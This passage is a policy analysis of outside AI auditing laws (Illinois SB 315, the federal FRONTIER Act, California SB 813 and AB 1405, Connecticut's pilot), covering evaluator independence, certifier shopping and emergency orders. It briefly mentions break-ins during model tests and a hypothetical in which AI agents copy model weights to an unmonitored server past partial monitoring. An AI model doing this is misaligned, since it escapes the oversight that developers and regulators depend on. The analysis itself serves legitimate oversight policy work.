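Some assessors evaluate models without the developer's invitation. METR evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, which was practical because anyone could download the weights. Uninvited researchers have to test closed models as customers, and the terms of service often forbid what they need to do, such as trying to get past a model's safeguards. The company can close their accounts or threaten to sue.

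*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and report what they find responsibly. Developers would also promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts, and an independent body would decide who qualifies, so that a company could not limit the protection to researchers it favors. Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter in support.

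American law only partly protects outside testers. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, but testing a chatbot for racial bias or bad medical advice may not count as security research. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing.

Brundage and colleagues support safe harbors only for researchers who follow established good practice, because a blanket exemption could leave the victims of a careless test with nobody to hold responsible. The summer's break-ins during model tests suggest they are right to worry. METR reported in August that an initial search of its own evaluations had found no similar break-ins.

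## Illinois's SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act: compulsory audits of the largest developers

METR has had inside access to AI companies only when they invited it. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would also require the very largest to keep a federally licensed assessor working year-round. The Illinois auditor will check whether a developer keeps its own safety promises, while the federal assessor would have to judge whether those promises are good enough.

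### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. The law follows California's SB 53 in requiring safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. Its audit requirement is new, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls it a move "from transparency to verification".

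The audit duty applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It begins on January 1, 2028. The duty to publish and follow a framework begins on the same day under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, so the first auditors may have little record of compliance with Illinois law to examine. However, California already requires companies of this size to have a framework.

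Each year the developer must retain "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the law's section on frameworks (quoted by DLA Piper). The auditor reports whether the developer complied and makes recommendations. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, the audit also covers the developer's internal controls, and the auditor must be competent to do the work.

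Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. AI auditors have nothing comparable to the written standards that financial auditors have had for decades, so for the first few years they will mostly decide for themselves what good practice is.

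McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) explains that the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result and that the law provides for the auditor's access to the company. A developer therefore can't turn the auditor away, as it could with METR. But it still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year.

The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report. It must also publish a redacted version and send copies to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Hoodline's *Illinois puts big AI on the hot seat* (2026). It must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward. Only the attorney general can seek penalties. These reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the larger sum is about two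 days' revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold.

### Compliance, not adequacy

The audits that Illinois requires cover only compliance. If a developer promised in its framework to withhold any model that scored above 99 percent on a hacking test, the auditor would have to accept the release of a model that scored 98 percent. The auditor could object if the framework omitted a subject that the law requires, and might recommend a lower limit, but doesn't have to assess whether the 99 percent limit is safe.

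A narrow audit can still detect many problems. In June, OpenAI's staff let a test continue despite a monitoring alarm. If a developer's framework forbids this, an auditor with access to the logs can find out whether it happened.

### Two tiers in the FRONTIER Act

The federal bill, H.R. 9925, adds the adequacy assessment that Illinois left out. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors, including Republican Scott Franklin and Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the sponsors took the bill from a longer proposal, the Great American AI Act. Obernolte and Trahan had released that proposal as a 269-page discussion draft for comment on June 4, according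 to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts from the usual threshold of 10^26 operations, then sorts developers into tiers using two financial tests. A developer must meet both tests to fall into a tier, and its affiliates' money counts toward them.

| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
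|---|---|---|
| Revenue over the past 36 months | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over the same period | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside check | Yearly compliance audit | The same audit, plus ongoing adequacy assessment by a licensed IVO |

The federal spending test covers some companies that Illinois's law misses. A startup that has spent $2 billion and earned $60 million in three years would need a federal audit but not an Illinois one. A company that earns $600 million a year and has spent $400 million on AI would need only the Illinois audit.

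The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. That is a strange choice, because the bill also requires officials to account for better algorithms and hardware, which let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power and money. That would be a reason to lower the thresholds.

The first tier resembles the Illinois audit. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with its own framework, has a right to see records, systems and staff, and can't have a financial interest in the developer. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and take no copies. But a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. If those requirements were demanding, a developer could no longer pass its audit by promising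 very little in its framework.

The fines are also heavier, at up to $1 million per violation per day. That would matter to a company that barely qualifies as very large, which earns about $4.6 million a day, but it might not matter to one that earns $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day. Commerce would publish a list of large developers that have registered. Because there are so few of them, it should easily spot one that has skipped its audit, whereas New York City has trouble spotting employers that skip theirs.

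Even the smallest frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. The federal definition is broader than California's because it includes theft of model weights or loss of control of a model even if nobody gets hurt. At least some of the break-ins of summer 2026 would probably have qualified.

### Permanent assessment of the largest developers

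A very large developer would have to retain a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO would assess whether the developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. Its assessment would have to cover models that only the developer's staff use, such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

The IVO reports at least every six months, and more often if it thinks the risks require it. It sends each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't veto the report or ask for changes first, as Anthropic could with some of METR's reviews. The developer must supply unredacted material, and the IVO must describe any important limit on what it saw.

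The public gets a redacted version of the report, and the developer must justify the redactions. If the Under Secretary or an attorney general thinks the developer has cut too much, the Under Secretary can read the full report and must rule on the redactions within 30 days. The same rule would have helped with METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, since someone outside the company could at least have judged whether the missing evidence needed to be secret.

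The bill is less clear about secrecy for the yearly compliance audit. One clause gives the Under Secretary access to a redacted audit report, but another seems to require the developer to hand over an unredacted copy of anything it redacts for publication, so Congress would need to choose between them.

### When the benefits outweigh the risk

The IVO's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it if its precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. The natural way to read this is

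expected benefits > probability of a catastrophe × its cost.

For example, a model might be expected to bring society $20 billion in benefits but could, in the worst case, contribute to a pandemic costing $2 trillion. The expected harm would equal the benefits if the probability of the worst case were 1 percent. The developer would pass if the IVO put the probability at 0.2 percent, which makes the expected harm $4 billion, and fail if the IVO put it at 2 percent, which makes it $40 billion. Nobody has a method that can reliably tell those two probabilities apart, so the verdict would depend heavily on the IVO's judgment. The IVO would also have to forecast the benefits, which people who test models for dangerous abilities have no special training to do.

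The definition has a second weakness that better measurement wouldn't fix. Suppose the developer in this example could halve the 0.2 percent risk for $10 million. Doing so would prevent $2 billion in expected harm, but the developer already passes without it. The benefits and the harm may also fall on different people, because customers and shareholders get much of the benefit, while a pandemic would kill people who had never used the model.

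The definition is still reasonably defensible. A rule that a model must pose no catastrophic risk would ban every frontier model, and a fixed limit on the probability of catastrophe would be just as hard to check. Requiring the IVO to weigh benefits against risk at least makes it form its own view of the danger, whereas most assessors today start from the developer's view. The Under Secretary could also require specific cheap precautions in the minimum rules for frameworks.

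### Licensing and losing a license

Applicants for an IVO license must submit a plan to the Under Secretary describing their tests and methods, how they will prescribe repairs, how they will keep up with the technology, and who will do the work. The Under Secretary may grant a license only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular dangers can advise on these decisions. An IVO may subcontract work, for instance to biology specialists, but remains responsible for the result.

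The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if its plan was materially misleading, if it seriously departs from the plan, if its methods become obsolete or if it loses its independence. An IVO also loses its license if a model it verified turns out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

This last rule gives an IVO a good reason to report problems. A developer may drop an assessor that criticizes it, but an IVO that stays silent about a fault could lose all its clients at once. The threat works only if somebody else finds the fault, which could take years or happen only after a disaster.

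The second tier would also start slowly. The duty to retain an IVO would begin a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO that has room for a client. If nobody qualified for a license, the duty would never begin. If Congress passed the bill on July 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of December. If the first such license came in April 2028, developers would have until April 2029 to retain an IVO, and the first reports could come as late as October 2029.

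### One finding, from report to filing

A hypothetical case shows how the deadlines work. A very large developer uses AI agents for its own research, and its IVO finds that the monitoring software reads only one in ten of the agents' actions. The IVO recommends that the company, before it starts using its next model, set the software to read every action of any agent that can access the model's weights.

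| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary |
| March 15 | Deadline for the developer to tell the IVO what it has done or will do (14 days) |
| March 22 | Deadline for the IVO's signed opinion on that answer (7 more days) |
| March 31 | Deadline for the developer to file its own report with the Under Secretary, including the IVO's opinion, and to publish the redacted assessment (30 days from the start) |

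On March 15 the developer replies that it will monitor half of the actions by September. A week later the IVO gives its opinion that this isn't enough, but the developer files everything on time and carries on.

A developer that refuses to make a repair may have broken no rule. The bill fines developers that miss a deadline, withhold access or misrepresent something important in a filing, but it doesn't list refusing a repair as a violation. Commerce must write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, which could close this gap. Until it does, the IVO's criticism puts pressure on the developer only because the government and the public can read it. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to see whether the developer had improved its monitoring.

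### From a referral to an emergency order

The government gets much stronger powers if the danger is imminent. If the same IVO learns on April 10 that the agents have copied the new model's weights to a server the company does not monitor, and decides that this poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. It must do so as soon as practicable and within 72 hours, so by April 13.

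The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, starting with a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order is issued, but the Secretary can skip this step if there is no time. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. Unless it provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its output.

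The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. If it asks on April 25, the Secretary has until May 25 to decide, and must show adequate evidence for the order. The provisional order expires on May 30, 45 days after it took effect. A decision on May 25 would leave the Secretary five days to issue a final order before the company could resume work. The Secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts.

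A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding. The developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, but filing the case doesn't suspend the order. The penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so willfully faces up to ten years in prison.

The main weakness is the trigger for halting a model. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a present or impending catastrophic risk, and it defines a catastrophic risk, much as SB 53 does, as only a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Neither definition specifies how likely the harm must be, so one Secretary could halt a model at a 1 percent chance of disaster and the next could wait for 50 percent. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but may ignore the advice and decide alone.

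The bill would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department's export controls on Claude Fable 5 followed no published procedure, and under this bill a developer could sue to stop a similar action. Officials could try to avoid the rule by giving another reason, such as foreign policy.

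### The developer still hires the assessor

The bill requires the developer to "retain" an IVO and does not specify who pays, but a company that retains a firm normally pays it. In the first tier, the bill forbids developers to make the auditor's fee depend on the result. It has no such ban for IVOs, and leaves their conflicts of interest and income sources to Commerce's rules.

IVOs would face the same pressure as the auditors whom Gujarat's factories hired, and the small market could make it worse. If six very large developers were divided equally among three IVOs, each IVO would have two clients and would lose half its clients if one left.

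The license rules work in the opposite direction, and the bill contains something like Gujarat's back-checks. The Under Secretary may at any time require an assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, and could assign it to a different IVO. But the bill sets no minimum share of assessments to recheck, so the Under Secretary can decide how many to recheck, if any.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office mentions another safeguard. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending and programs for Congress, would report every year on the market for IVOs and recommend ways to protect their independence. These reports would help Congress notice a problem but wouldn't fix it. Congress could reduce the conflict more directly by having Commerce assign the IVOs and pay them from a levy on developers.

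### Immunity from lawsuits

Victims of a disaster could rarely sue the IVO that had approved the model. The bill protects an IVO from all federal and state claims over losses from a catastrophic risk if it was licensed when it made the assessment. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that met its legal obligations and followed the Under Secretary's rules and guidance cannot be found to have committed willful misconduct.

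If an IVO carelessly skips a test and the model later carries out a cyberattack that destroys $3 billion of property, the owners could sue the developer but not the IVO, because the IVO was only careless and nobody was hurt. By contrast, the women with PIP breast implants had a chance of winning damages from a negligent certifier.

The usual reason for such immunity is that few firms would enter the market without it. A firm that earns $20 million from an assessment can't risk a $3 billion judgment, and insurers might refuse to cover it. But the bill could instead cap damages at some multiple of the fee, so that a careless IVO would still risk losing money. As the bill is written, a careless IVO mainly risks losing its license. The bill forbids IVOs to knowingly misrepresent anything in their reports, but its fines apply only to developers. General federal law on false statements to the government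 would presumably still apply.

### Most applications stay outside, and so do the states

The Illinois audit and the FRONTIER Act, like SB 53, do not cover ordinary uses of AI such as hiring tools. Newsom raised a related objection when he vetoed a broader California bill in 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he thought the bill imposed strict standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether anyone used the model in a high-risk setting.

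The sponsors see the narrow scope as an advantage. Franklin argued that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", and Obernolte stressed the focus on the largest developers and most advanced models. Their reasoning is fair for dangers that come from the model itself. Congress would leave discrimination in hiring to employment law and the states.

States would keep that role because the bill overrides their laws in only three areas of catastrophic risk: developer transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. They could still regulate companies that use AI, protect minors, and enforce laws that apply to everyone. New York City's bias audits should survive because they apply to employers. A summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the bill would override.

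The bill does not delay this override, but it would give large developers a year to publish their federal frameworks and arrange an audit. If Congress passed it in July 2027, California might be unable to enforce its framework rules for a year before the federal ones applied, and Illinois's audits might never happen. The Great American AI Act would have overridden a wider set of state laws, but for only three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's override has no end date, so the states could not try something stricter if the federal audits proved weak.

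### Supporters and critics

Fathom (2026), which promotes IVOs, welcomed the bill as the most complete federal plan yet for outside verification. Xinhua reports that when OpenAI supported two California laws on AI auditors in September, it also urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. That does not necessarily mean OpenAI supports this bill, whose thresholds depend on computing power and money rather than on what a model can do. A capability test would be better at catching a small but dangerous model, but someone would have to test the model before knowing whether the law applied to it.

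The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the same two California laws because they would create a state auditing regime before national and international standards were finished. A single federal law would remove the conflict between states but not the shortage of standards. Dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits, and lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026).

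Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but thinks that oversight will come too late without truly independent verification and records that companies make at the time of the events. The bill makes developers and IVOs keep their assessments and the supporting material for five years, but it doesn't clearly require developers to log what their models do. Anthropic could find its January break-in only because it had kept the test records. An IVO that visits every six months couldn't search records that a company had already deleted.

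### After the midterms

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. If the current Congress does not pass it before the next one begins on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The Great American AI Act was never formally introduced, and Newsweek describes federal lawmakers as considering what to do about AI in the next Congress.

California moved first when Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill on December 7, 2026, to strengthen SB 53 (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act*, 2026). The bill would have the state assign "embedded evaluators" to every developer that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, compared with a threshold that works out to roughly $333 million a year for the FRONTIER Act's lower tier. Developers would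 also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, and report incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk.

The ASSURE Act differs most from the other two in who chooses the evaluator. The state would choose, so developers could not shop for a lenient evaluator or dismiss a strict one. If the state also paid evaluators from a common pool, the arrangement would resemble the one that made Gujarat's auditors more honest. But an evaluator who works inside a company for a long time may adopt its staff's views, so the state might want to rotate evaluators between companies.

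The bill would also let California's Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the bill's text, says that it lowers the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, the EU's figure. It also says that the bill treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems could build ever more capable successors with little human help, as a catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill, subject to technical corrections, and reports that several OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees have praised it. He rejects the complaint that such laws protect big companies from competition, because these duties fall on those companies and not on their smaller rivals.

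Supporters also argue that the matter is urgent. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of Secure AI Project, one of the groups behind the bill, told followers that full recursive self-improvement could possibly begin in 2027. On the timetable above, the FRONTIER Act's first IVO reports might not arrive until late 2029.

If Congress revived the FRONTIER Act unchanged, it would probably block the embedded evaluators, because outside assessment of catastrophic risk is one of the three areas the act closes to the states. The power to suspend a model does not clearly fall in any of the three. California might then be able to halt a dangerous model but have no evaluators inside the company to warn the state.

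## California's SB 813 and Connecticut's pilot: voluntary certification by approved private bodies

The yearly audits in Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act apply only to companies that train the largest models. To cover ordinary products, such as a hospital's triage software or a bank's chatbot, a state could approve private assessors and let companies decide whether to hire one. California and Connecticut passed such laws in 2026. Neither law gives companies much reason to take part, although California's bill originally offered them immunity from most lawsuits over injuries.

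### Private regulators that compete for customers

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first proposed the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they start from two problems: governments struggle to turn their aims into technical rules quickly enough, and if they leave the rules to industry, private companies end up making decisions about values that elected governments should make, such as how much risk to accept in return for cheaper services.

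Hadfield and Clark propose that a government set an outcome, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators, each of which would find its own way of achieving it. Companies would have to buy the services of one regulator but could choose which, so the regulators would compete on price and method.

For hiring software, the outcome might be a limit on unjustified differences between groups of applicants. One private regulator might demand written reports from employers, while another might connect its software to theirs and test a sample of decisions every night. The government would judge both regulators by how their clients' applicants fared. New York City's Local Law 144 does almost the reverse, since it prescribes how to calculate differences between groups but doesn't require any particular result.

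This only works if the government can measure the outcome. It can do that for hiring decisions or fraudulent payments, which are frequent, but hardly at all for rare disasters. Suppose a strict regulator has 100 clients, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a serious accident every year, and a lax regulator has 100 clients whose chance is three times as high. Over ten years, the government would expect one accident in the first group and three in the second, a difference that could easily be due to luck. It would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which takes much of the technical knowledge it was supposed not to need.

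Hadfield and Clark hope that private regulators can operate in many countries, licensed by each, and that governments will recognize one another's tests. They don't expect regulatory markets to work everywhere.

### Certification in exchange for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes the compulsory purchase voluntary. Ball wrote it while a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes IVOs. A government commission would license private bodies, and a frontier developer could choose one, meet its standards and undergo a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort, the law of negligence and other civil wrongs, over harm that somebody else caused by misusing its model.

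Ball compares AI to the telephone network. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he expects AI to become just as basic to the economy. It would then have so many possible misuses that no developer could pay for them all. He adds that tort cases are unpredictable and that only about half of the money awarded reaches the victims. The comparison is fair for everyday fraud but weaker for weapons or large cyberattacks, because a developer can train its model to refuse to help with them, while a phone company has no similar control over what callers say.

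A developer would lose the protection by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. It also wouldn't cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, so Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI over the July 2026 break-in. If a private body was negligent, the commission could revoke its license, and all of its clients would lose their protection at once.

Ball designed this for developers of frontier models and left out physical products such as self-driving cars, but the California bill that followed covered every kind of AI.

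### How SB 813 lost its immunity

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final law and summaries of the earlier versions. The first version, from February 2025, was about how long occupational therapists must keep records. In March, Senator Jerry McNerney replaced the text with a plan that Fathom sponsored. The attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would be a complete defense against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

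| Version | Who approves the assessors | Who sets the standard | What a company gains in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Each private body | A complete defense, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | Each private body, within the attorney general's minimum rules | A presumption of reasonable care, which the victim can rebut |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | Each private body, in a plan it submits to the commission | Nothing |
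| July 2026 | A state agency | The commission, at two levels | An audit counts as evidence |
| September 2026 (final) | Government Operations Agency | Left open | An audit counts as evidence |

The Senate's appropriations committee shelved the bill in May 2025, and Sen. Jerry McNerney revived it the following January without the legal protection. By the summer, it had two levels of standard. A vendor of hiring software, for example, could have used the minimum standard to show that it obeyed state law and the advanced one to show that it did substantially better. In June, McNerney's office announced that California would become "the first state to create voluntary standards" for responsible AI development.

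The California Chamber of Commerce objected in a letter that the commission's seven members could not know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, includes the letter and suggests giving the commission more staff or expert working groups. On August 24, McNerney instead removed the commission and both levels of standard from the bill.

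The Assembly approved SB 813 by 67 votes to 6 on August 30, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the same day with no votes against, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 9. Some earlier commentary describes it as having failed.

### What California enacted

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to McNerney's office. The Government Operations Agency then has a year to decide how an organization can apply to become an IVO, what qualifications it needs and when it should lose its status. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff, can manage conflicts of interest and are free of control by the companies they assess. An IVO may charge these companies a market-rate fee, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

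The law no longer contains the first step in Hadfield and Clark's plan, in which the government sets the outcome. The agency must convene working groups, including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards. But it does not have to set a minimum level of safety for products, and the law does not define a certificate. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. Two IVOs could therefore test the same medical chatbot differently and reach opposite conclusions, and the law gives customers no way to tell which to believe.

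SB 813 explicitly doesn't require any company to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "new audit requirements".

One small legal benefit remains. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that somebody audited the system under a standard identified through the new law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This probably adds little, because courts could already consider whether a company had followed good safety practices. The clause may also help victims, because it applies whatever the auditor concluded. A victim's lawyer could ask what the auditor found and why the company did nothing about it.

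#### The register of auditors

Newsom signed a companion law by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan on the same day. It requires the same agency to open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit," meaning an audit of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows its SB 53 safety framework would presumably count.

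Registered auditors may not audit their own work. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the past year, had an important role in the matter under review at the audited company. Staff can't negotiate a job with the company during the audit, though they can take one as soon as it ends. An earlier version would have made them wait 12 months.

The auditor's report must describe any important gaps in the evidence or access, and the auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years, so an investigator could recheck the audit later. But neither California law gives an auditor the right to see a company's systems. The report goes to the company, which doesn't have to publish it, even if the findings are unfavorable.

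Registration is also weak evidence of competence. Auditors must describe their methods and the standards they apply but don't have to pass an exam, and the state must announce that registration is not an endorsement. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules on independence and reporting, and their licensing board would investigate them. The agency can remove other auditors for misconduct after giving them a chance to correct it.

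The agency estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The law allows fees that cover the reasonable cost of running the register. If the lower figure still holds and 50 auditors share the whole cost equally, each would pay $100,000 a year, a minor expense for a large accounting firm but a significant one for a small nonprofit.

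### Connecticut's pilot

Governor Ned Lamont signed Connecticut's law on May 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026). One section of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) creates a pilot program running from July 1, 2027, to June 30, 2030. The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs and must run the program within its existing budget.

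Connecticut asks its applicants for more than California does. An applicant must name the risks it will check, propose an acceptable level for each, and explain how it will measure whether models stay within that level. For a chatbot that answers medical questions, an applicant might propose that no more than one answer in 10,000 recommends a dangerous dose. The department then signs an agreement with each IVO defining the scope of its work and minimum auditing standards. The state therefore has some control, but a private body makes the first proposal about how much risk the public should accept, which is the kind of decision Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to make.

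Connecticut's IVOs must have procedures for reassessing a model after any material change, including a change in its training data or intended use. This should make it harder for a company to have one version certified and sell another. Companies must also take part "in a manner that is transparent to the public", though the details depend on the agreements.

A certificate gives a company only a little help in court. If the medical chatbot recommends the wrong dose and a patient is injured, the company can show the jury a certificate covering that risk, and the jury decides how much weight to give it. The company can't use the certificate against the attorney general or a state agency. In private lawsuits, the certificate applies only to claims of personal injury or property damage. That excludes discrimination cases and most privacy cases, even though privacy is one of the pilot's subjects.

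The law makes exceptions for companies that acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a repair it required. Oddly, the wording suspends the whole rule for such companies, including its ban on using certificates against the attorney general. According to a bill summary from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), the exceptions make the certificate inadmissible, which is presumably what legislators intended.

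The commissioner can remove an IVO if a model it certified causes the harm that the IVO was supposed to check for, but only if the harm reveals a serious weakness in the IVO's methods. This is fairer than punishing every accident, since even a good certifier will sometimes approve a product that later hurts someone.

The department must evaluate the pilot by December 31, 2028, only 18 months after it begins. The department will need some of that time to approve the IVOs, which must then find clients and assess their models. It may learn whether companies want certificates, but it will probably have too few cases to tell whether certified products are safer.

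### Choosing the lenient certifier

Both states let the company choose its assessor, so a company can shop around for a lenient one. Suppose a company sells an assistant that tells elderly patients when to take their medicine. A certificate would bring in $1 million of extra profit, and customers can't tell one certifier's approval from another's. The strict certifier charges $150,000 and can be expected to find faults that cost $500,000 to fix. The lax one charges $100,000 and would ask for only $50,000 of repairs. The company's gain is

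value of the certificate − fee − cost of repairs.

It gains $350,000 with the strict certifier and $850,000 with the lax one. The strict certifier can't win this customer by cutting its price, because the customer would gain only $500,000 even if the certification were free.

#### When losing the license matters

The threat of revocation can change which certifier the company chooses. Suppose the company would lose the certificate's full value of $1 million if the state revoked the lax certifier's license. It should then prefer the strict certifier only if it thinks the chance of revocation is above 50 percent. If revocation would also cost the company $1.5 million in refunds and canceled contracts, the threshold falls to 20 percent, because a 20 percent chance of losing $2.5 million offsets the lax certifier's $500,000 advantage.

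Under Ball's plan, each client also has to worry about the others. Suppose each client of the lax certifier has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster that leads the state to revoke the certifier's license. With four clients the chance of revocation is about 19 percent, and with five it is about 23 percent. The fifth company should therefore go to the strict certifier, while the first four have no reason to leave. If the state revoked the license after only half of such disasters, the lax certifier could keep eight clients.

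Ball describes this penalty as a blunt instrument for serious misconduct. A commission might hesitate to use it against a certifier with many clients, since it would also punish companies that had done nothing wrong. In Connecticut, removing one of five IVOs could leave a large share of the certified companies looking for another certifier.

#### When the risk of a lawsuit matters

Liability can have the same effect without any action by the state. Revocation aside, if the faults that the lax certifier misses have a 10 percent chance of causing an injury for which a court would award $8 million, the expected damages are $800,000. The strict certifier's repairs would remove that danger. The choice of certifier then depends on how much protection a certificate gives in court. The reductions in the table are only illustrative.

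| Effect of the certificate in court | Expected damages with the lax certifier | Gain with the lax certifier | Gain with the strict certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete immunity | $0 | $850,000 | $350,000 |
| A presumption that halves expected damages | $400,000 | $450,000 | $350,000 |
| Evidence that reduces them by a tenth | $720,000 | $130,000 | $350,000 |
| No effect | $800,000 | $50,000 | $350,000 |

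The company chooses the strict certifier only if it expects to pay more than $500,000 in damages. The immunity in the first version of SB 813 would have removed the company's main financial reason to care about the missed faults. The presumption that replaced immunity might have had much the same effect. The weak evidence rules that California and Connecticut adopted leave most of that incentive in place.

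A small company may choose the lax certifier anyway. A company with only $3 million can't pay more than that, so its expected damages are $300,000 at most. Compulsory insurance is one proposed remedy.

A weak legal benefit also makes all certificates less attractive. If the certificate in the example were worth $300,000 instead of $1 million, the company would lose $350,000 by going to the strict certifier. It could still gain $150,000 from the lax one if it ignored the risk of a lawsuit, but if it took that risk seriously, it would buy neither.

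Customers could solve much of this problem by learning which certifier to trust. If hospitals' preference for the strict certifier made its approval worth at least $500,000 more to the company, the company would choose that certifier even without a threat from the state or the courts. To know which certifier to trust, customers would need someone to publish how each certifier's clients performed. California's IVOs must report every year on their methods and funding, but not on accidents involving the products they assessed.

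### Fathom's case and its critics

Fathom has promoted this model more than anyone else. Its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* argues that technical experts would write better tests than legislators and could revise them as the technology changed. Companies would compete to be safe because customers would value a seal of approval. States could recognize one another's certificates, as they do driver's licenses, which would avoid 50 conflicting sets of rules. As a precedent, Fathom cites Underwriters Laboratories, which tested and certified consumer products such as smoke alarms in the twentieth century.

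The argument about speed is persuasive. SB 813 took almost 18 months to get from Fathom's plan to the governor's signature, and several generations of models came out in the meantime. The smoke alarm is a less convincing precedent, because nobody has a test for a general-purpose assistant as simple as filling a room with smoke and seeing whether the alarm sounds.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* also stresses that the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standard would be separate. In Connecticut, however, an IVO proposes the acceptable level of risk and then tests against it, so the tester also helps set the standard.

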